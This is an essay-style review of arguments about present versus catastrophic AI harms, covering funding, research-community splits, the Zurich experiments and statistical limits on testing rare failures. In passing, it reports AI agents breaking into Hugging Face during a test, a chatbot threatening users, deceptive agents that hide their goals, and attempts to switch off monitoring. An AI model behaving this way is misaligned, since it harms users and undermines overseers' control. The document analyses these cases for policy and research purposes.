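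Researchers can avoid this by provoking the failure in a laboratory, with questions written to trigger it, and testing the filter on those. They then need to know whether the laboratory conditions resemble real use, because the results can be badly misleading if they don't. For example, the company Epic reported high accuracy in internal tests of its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but in hospitals the tool missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, the tool could therefore "predict" sepsis from its treatment, information that isn't available in time on a real ward.

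Engineers have often learned about safety by releasing something, watching it and correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly more realistic conditions, which yielded better data for the next. The process took more than twenty years because mistakes on the road can have serious consequences. Regulators have learned this way too. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading during a sudden fall. Kasirzadeh (2025) points out in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that aviation, nuclear power and medicine all pair technical standards with rules that change as evidence accumulates. She thinks lawmakers should start with specific failures they can observe, though she would keep unlikely catastrophes in view. According to the AI Now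 Institute's *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, likewise pointed to established risk assessment methods in November 2026 and distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2024 that lawmakers do not know what they are regulating until someone can explain how using AI differs from using Google or the rest of the internet. He calls this difference the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people already face from existing tools.

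Suppose that 2% of people who try to make a certain poison succeed with a search engine and 3% succeed with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is one percentage point, so a rule that attributes all 3% to it would be too strict. Measuring marginal risk is sensible, but the result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If each new chatbot adds another point, the tenth will bring the rate to 12%, even though none looked dangerous compared with the one before. Regulators can avoid this problem by always comparing new models with the tools people had before chatbots.

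Casado's firm invests in AI companies, so he has as clear an interest in light regulation as the one Gebru sees behind the companies' warnings. His argument has to be judged on its merits, as theirs does. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from justice, because Casado wants lawmakers to hold back until they can show what is new about AI, while DAIR wants them to act at once and put the burden of proof on the companies.

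Waiting for evidence also favours harms that are easy to trace. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually find the fault, and the manufacturer suffers for it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. An algorithm that slightly worsened the lives of a hundred million people might never meet Casado's standard. Even for cars, today's safety standards took over a century to develop, and in the early decades most people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

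### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity and the internet did, over decades, while people remain in control of it. When they assess a possible harm, they consider what kind of uncertainty surrounds it and do not require that it has already happened.

They call a risk *speculative* if nobody knows whether it is really zero and further research could find out. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and more observations settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war within ten years is different, in their view, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observations now can't settle it.

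Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as by far the most speculative of the major risks. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They answer that nobody would give such a system that much power, because organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would soon be taken out of service. They consider it an important engineering problem that a system might pretend to be well-behaved, and developers already test for this.

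They also reject the usual way of weighing such dangers, which is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or set of rules for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Even if preparation is worthwhile whenever a disaster is more than 1% likely, a government cannot apply that threshold if it cannot tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

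Their alternative is *resilience*, which means acting in advance so that shocks do less damage, wherever they come from. Much of this happens outside the AI model. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would strengthen email filters and browser security. Against biological weapons, they would control dangerous materials and screen orders for them. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which summarises their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, also proposes disconnecting power plants from the internet.

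Some of these measures, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, such as the open release of powerful models, could backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release because it prevents a few companies from controlling everything, but they admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning licences, bans on open models and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because one leak or failure could undo the protection.

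### What they concede about rare disasters

In October 2026, after Coxon's resignation had put extinction on front pages, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think the people giving the warnings are sincere but mistaken. However, they begin by agreeing with the AI safety and effective altruist communities that society systematically spends too little on protection from catastrophes.

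Their main example is pandemics. In 2019, before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At $2 per person, the whole world would have paid about $15 billion a year. Five percent of the world economy in 2019 was about $4.4 trillion, enough to pay for nearly three centuries of preparation.

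At least eleven high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and most had no effect. Even after COVID-19 demonstrated the harm, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparation.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity worse, because the field has no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, warned in 2022 that losses could far exceed what insurers could absorb, and it does not cover severe state-backed attacks. Years before AI agents could attack anything, Narayanan was teaching undergraduates about cascading failures that could take down most of the internet. So when Dario Amodei said that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet, Narayanan and Kapoor thought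 the wording was overheated but the possibility was worth studying. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) makes a similar argument about the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but notes that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

This concession weakens the argument from evidence more than it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. If an actual pandemic did not bring adequate funding, waiting for demonstrated harm does not ensure a response even when the harm arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor can support preparing for pandemics years ahead because people know how a virus spreads and kills. They still refuse to extend that reasoning to an AI takeover, because they think there may be no path to one.

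### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to the original essay in 2025. It expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people, perhaps within two to ten years, so it disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about nearly everything that follows from that forecast. Two of its objections don't depend on the forecast.

One objection is that speculative risks can't be clearly separated from other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a risk people can reasonably estimate, but forecasters disagree about that estimate too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the future would give either nuclear war or an AI catastrophe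 a probability of 0% or 100%. Without that knowledge, people have to estimate both risks by arguing about precedents and how far to depart from them. The AI Futures Project admits that this is harder for AI, but considers the difference one of degree.

The other objection is that even a sound distinction would be a bad guide to action. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others said this required too many unproven assumptions and trusted that the world usually stays much the same. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are making the second group's mistake of letting uncertainty about a danger lead them to act as if there were certainly none.

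The pandemic example weakens this case less than it seems to. Pandemics had happened before, so this one was never speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, and they use pandemics in their newsletter as a model of a well-grounded risk. The AI Futures Project anticipates this answer and replies that many people at the time did dismiss the danger for lack of evidence. That is a fair warning that officials may not apply the category as Narayanan and Kapoor intended. But the reply also makes the two sound more passive than they are. They define speculative risks as ones that research can resolve, as when astronomers investigated the asteroid YR4.

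A more damaging objection concerns the claim that organisations give AI important work only after it has proved itself. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. It also notes that the social network X briefly took down its chatbot Grok after an updated version began calling itself "MechaHitler", then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. Some hospitals are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the least cautious users may determine how quickly AI is used for important decisions.

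Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and less while companies are developing it. The Hugging Face attack is a further difficulty for this view, because no customer had asked the agents to carry it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Better security at Hugging Face, a resilience measure, might have stopped the attack, but gradual adoption could not have.

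The two camps have since found some agreement. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) support transparency rules, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems alone. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this danger speculative, so their support suggests that they will accept precautions against it that impose little burden and restrict few people.

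### What each argument would pay for

The three arguments agree in refusing to make hypothetical superintelligence the centre of safety research. They differ over nearly everything else:

| Argument | Would fund | Would not fund |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Audits of systems in use, enforcement of existing law, disclosure of training data, small tools for defined tasks | Research on imagined future minds, ever larger general models |
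| Evidence | Records of real failures, comparisons of AI with existing tools, repairs whose effect someone can measure | Safeguards against failures nobody has observed, new rules before anyone has shown a marginal risk |
| Normal technology | Pandemic and cyber defences, incident reporting, research on how attackers really use AI | Licences and bans that keep AI in few hands, programmes that depend on guessed probabilities of extinction |

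People who put demonstrated harms first would disagree about how to respond to the chatbot that gave instructions for making poisonous gas. DAIR's principles would hold the company responsible for the output and require it to disclose what it trained the model on. Casado would first ask whether the same instructions are easy to find online. Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the money on controlling the chemicals, which also protects people from poisoners who don't use chatbots.

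DAIR, Casado, and Narayanan and Kapoor would divide differently over a detector for AI systems that hide what they are doing. DAIR would consider it a distraction unless the deception was hurting someone. Casado's standard would allow research on it, because testers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but would not allow a new law until someone had shown the added risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund a detector that works on today's models, as ordinary engineering, but would be much less willing to fund four years of work on one for a system that does not exist yet.

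## The case that the two belong together, and whether they compete in practice

Volunteers who had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement also cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the American health-care algorithm, in a Time article that year. They were answering the complaint they had heard most often, that the statement distracted people from present harms. They argued that present and future harms share some causes, so nobody needs to choose between them.

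### Shared causes

Seth Baum had already rejected the choice between the two in a 2016 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as had Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh in a short 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. The volunteers then named two causes.

The first cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. The volunteers' example is the health-care algorithm, which predicted cost instead of need. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that covers up messes has the same fault. The second cause is competition combined with weak accountability. The volunteers say that Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users, and that the Dutch tax administration replaced human judgment with software to gain efficiency. They expect the same pressures to push organisations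 into giving more capable systems control of factories, companies and armies.

They propose four measures against both causes:

- public oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI companies
- human control of critical decisions
- a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society

But problems with the same cause may still need different remedies. Obermeyer and colleagues could check their repair of the health-care software against records of illness, but no such records exist for an AI agent that might be hiding its goals. Audits are easier to apply to both kinds of problem, because a legal right to inspect a company's systems is useful whether the inspector is looking for biased scores or for attempts to switch off monitoring. The Dutch case fits the argument least well, since better AI design would have left the repayment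 rule in place. The volunteers concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

A better reason for the two communities to cooperate is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists papers that found that toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and the training that makes chatbots behave well can harm these groups, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes dialect for abuse will block harmless remarks, and a team that tests only how much abuse gets through will not notice.

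### A wider meaning for "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition of AI safety that would remove the need to choose. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Both an audit of the health-care software and a detector for deceptive agents would then count as safety research.

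They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Researchers and organisations often reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering. Either habit marginalises bias, misinformation and privacy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be best, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. The answer matters in practice because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. They conclude that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes should work more closely together, that both should have a voice in political discussions of AI safety, and that everyone should judge each project on its merits.

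The wider definition would bring bias researchers into more meetings about AI safety, but it would not settle how funders should weigh a present injustice against a catastrophe that may never happen. Disagreement over that question is largely why people disagree about the merits of projects. Some of the people the definition would include may not want to join. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety "on safety's existing terms". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, add that merging the communities might be undesirable, because separate groups can follow lines of inquiry that a single group would dilute.

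### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to care about present harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms that weaken a society until it cannot recover from the next shock. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as points on one continuum, along which power becomes more unequal and people have less say over their own lives.

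The harms could bring down a society only if they made one another worse. A thousand separate injustices would be a great wrong, but they would not have that effect by themselves. For example, fake videos might lead voters to doubt real evidence. Those voters may then ignore a report that welfare software is cutting off the wrong families, so the software stays in use, and the families it hurts stop trusting the government. That makes the next fake video about the government easier to believe.

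*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a related mechanism, in which present AI harms make other disasters more likely or more severe. Even a small increase in yearly risk could matter. If a country had a 0.1% chance each year of a war it could not recover from, its chance over a century would be about 10%. If AI-generated propaganda doubled the yearly chance, the chance over a century would rise to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates. The paper proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

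Accumulative collapse is itself an anticipated failure, so it doesn't satisfy people who want to start from evidence. They can still accept much of the work meant to prevent it, since that work also helps people who are being harmed now. The argument gives people who fund research on catastrophes a reason to support work on some demonstrated harms, but not all. Harms that damage courts, elections or trust in evidence could plausibly make other harms worse, while an assistant that sometimes sends an email to the wrong person probably couldn't.

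### Why a fixed budget still forces a ranking

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial against talk of doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Most people can care about both, but funding both is harder. The computer scientist Mark Riedl has objected that research funding and attention are limited.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, report Riedl's objection and answer it with ordinary risk management. Companies routinely manage very different risks at once. A chemical manufacturer has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which it can no longer operate as it does now. Managers often place risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. In a tentative example, Sætra and Danaher give extinction a low likelihood and a very high impact, and bias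 an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. Each response should be proportionate to the risk. An organisation can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. Society could therefore acknowledge the danger of extinction but tolerate it for now.

The grid gives the two sides a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show how to weigh likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher also expect little interest in the grid from critics such as Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who see talk of existential risk as the product of a harmful ideology.

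Shared causes also do not remove the need to rank present and future harms. Imagine a funder who can afford only one of three projects: an audit of biased software, a detector for deceptive agents, or a tool that helps with both problems. The tool does 60% as much for each problem as the specialised project would. If the funder gives the two problems equal weight, each specialised project is worth 0.5 and the tool is worth 0.6, so she should buy the tool. If she gives present harms three quarters of the weight, the audit is worth 0.75 and the tool is still worth 0.6, so she should buy the audit.

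The total budget might not be fixed, though. The volunteers who wrote in Time want AI companies to fund safety from what they now spend on making systems more capable. If that happened, both communities could gain. Publicity about extinction might also attract money that would otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI. Whether it has taken anything away from work on present harms is an empirical question.

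### What the distraction claim requires

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), assesses the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype causes the distraction. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that fear of extinction then grew because development had sped up. Even if the talk did create the hype, the claim would still need evidence that the hype reduced work on present harms.

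Another version of the distraction argument concerns technology executives who resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this could distract from present harms, but ask whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

The distraction could also affect several groups. Ordinary people might worry less about bias, researchers might stop studying it, funders might stop paying for it, or legislators might run out of time for it. Evidence about one group is only weak evidence about the others.

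### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from three online experiments at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, each for only one experiment. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

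Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

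Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the questions about likelihood and impact after the first experiment, because they realised that "capable" might mix the two together. The effects of the headlines about existential risk were:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
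|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
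| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too. Only one result suggests that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the scale, and the result just missed the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the reported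 figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That range includes a small fall, but not one as large as in the second experiment.

Participants in the third experiment also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies, and balanced them by ideology and gender, but they were not a random sample of the public. The ratings only compare AI risks with one another, so they don't show whether voters care about AI more than about housing or hospitals.

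Public worry also differs from money or legislation because it doesn't have to be divided between the two kinds of risk. A participant can give both a higher score on a ten-point scale, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. The committee may also pay more attention to its expert advisers than to the public, and those advisers have studied the subject for years, whereas the participants answered right after reading five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did measure support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the article's main text gives no results for them.

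*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, also counts the experiments only as evidence against distraction in individuals, not as evidence about what institutions discuss, fund or regulate. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, overstates the experiments' findings when it cites them to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

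### What researchers publish

Three studies have measured the divide in the research literature. Roytburg and Miller selected their 6,442 papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers on other subjects. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, but this figure covers only the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690 in the collection, who had at least two papers.

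They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone. Other evidence of separation is stronger. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

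Two groups can work separately without competing. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with eye surgeons, for example, but the two don't compete for patients.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in AI ethics and AI safety engage with the other field. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

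They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", meaning that the paper scored low on both. This group includes papers that never mentioned the other field (about 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers) and papers that mentioned it but did not discuss its positions in any depth (21% and 34%). They classed only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", so open hostility was rarer than the public quarrel suggests. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to fall into this group, at 1.5% against 0.3%.

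The scores are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only fair to moderate. It improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which may have drawn them towards its scores.

The 59 papers that connected the two fields in depth were mostly about values and governance. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, while 20% of disengaged papers did. So the two fields had done little joint work on the engineering problems that supporters of unity say the fields share.

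### Has safety research displaced ethics research?

Silva and Oduro provide the most direct evidence on whether one field is growing at the other's expense. They counted 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but stayed at 5 to 7% of the total. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

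Ethics research grew over this period. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and the share on ethics rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety's share also rose, and its gain came from papers on neither subject, which fell from about 95% of the total to 88%. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, 4.2% of papers in 2025 were on ethics, close to the six-year average of 4.1%.

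A stable share doesn't rule out displacement. Public concern about AI grew a lot after ChatGPT, and without competition from safety, ethics' share might have risen to 8 or 10%. Young researchers who would once have studied fairness may have chosen safety, while others took their places. To find out, someone would have to follow individual researchers, or compare universities that received new safety funding with similar ones that didn't.

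The result also depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro gave a language model each paper's title and abstract and a narrow definition of safety, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second model agreed with 98% of the first model's decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading, but the two agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition, which includes ordinary reliability. Of the 1,882 papers that they called safety and that also appear in Silva and Oduro's newer count, only 27% qualified as safety under the narrow definition.

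Even the narrow category contains little about the disasters that critics call speculative. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpreting how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well, and only 28 papers were about controlling untrustworthy systems, deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If safety research did displace ethics research, most of the papers that displaced it were about the workings and weaknesses of AI models, not about extinction.

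Silva and Oduro object mainly to what this growing field leaves out. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro's definitions usually place work on bias under ethics, which makes some of this gap inevitable, so they also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The steady share of papers on ethics does not resolve this complaint, because funding and government attention for "AI safety" may still miss the people whose problems the label excludes.

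### Money and law

There is little evidence about funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study it, though they suspect that money and politics may be the main causes of hostility between the fields. Silva and Oduro say that AI safety gained its position partly through financial influence, but they counted papers and did not measure funding.

A few grants made before the warnings of 2023 can be compared with grants made after them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

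The extinction statement therefore did not make funding for work on present harms collapse immediately. But foundations take months to decide on grants, and after ChatGPT they had reason to spend more on every kind of AI work. DAIR might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. These grants also went to only a few organisations, with no matching figures for AI safety, so they can't show how the two fields' shares of the money have changed.

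The record in government is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At Britain's AI Safety Summit days after the order was issued, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, and the fourth concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

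The clearest imbalance is in the rules that leading AI companies have written for themselves. These commit a company to act when tests show that a model is dangerous in a specified way. Silva and Oduro report that the rules concentrate on three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so they would not require a company to act if its model served Black users much worse than white users. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Companies must still obey discrimination law and may have other policies on bias, so the omission does not prove displacement. But the rules influence which tests companies build, and the Zurich experiments could not have detected such an effect.

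## What a clean record can and cannot show about rare failures

AI companies' own safety rules let them go ahead if their tests expose no danger. If the released system then hurts nobody, people who start from demonstrated harms have no harm to study. Either result is more reassuring the more trials there are behind it, but reassurance about rare failures usually requires far more trials than anyone can run.

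### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and one use does not affect another. The chance that it gets through a single use is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

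p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. Eypasch and colleagues took it from *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done thirty operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 10%.

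The same formula gives these limits for a chatbot with a billion uses a day:

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A chatbot that passes 1,000 tests may still fail 3 million times a day, or it may never fail. If a chatbot gives out instructions for a poisonous gas once in ten million queries, a developer would have to run about 30 million tests before finding no failures became surprising.

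The last column is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models and finds that the result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, more often than GPT-OSS did. The two models would therefore rank in opposite orders depending on whether a tester counted only gibberish or only missing refusals.

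### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Aviation faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers programs that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures come at a constant rate, such a program runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure is also too few for a good estimate. By the rule of three, testers would have to run ten copies for about 340,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence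 that the program meets the required rate.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also examined this difficulty in a 1993 paper. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the two papers canonical on the subject. They add that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish confidence in critical software, and that engineers usually also need to know how the software works inside.

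Software teams normally fix each bug as it appears during testing, and a statistical model can then predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. The line they fitted to these results shows the failure rate falling by a factor of about four with each repair.

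A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours. To meet the standard, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. If each repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of four, the team would have to find and fix 23 bugs. Testing finds the common bugs first, so each remaining bug is about four times rarer than the one before and takes about four times as long to appear. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming, generously, that the trend continued perfectly.

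Repairs also make the evidence harder to interpret. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, and the licence rested on qualitative arguments, not on the test.

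Suppose the system fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright calculate that the second test should be longer than the original and require 5,635 clean demands, because an early failure suggests that the software may have more faults. Repeating the original test would be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the 999 successes. If the failure had come on the first demand, the second test should require 6,634 clean demands. The second test can be shorter than the original only if the first failure comes after demand 2,033.

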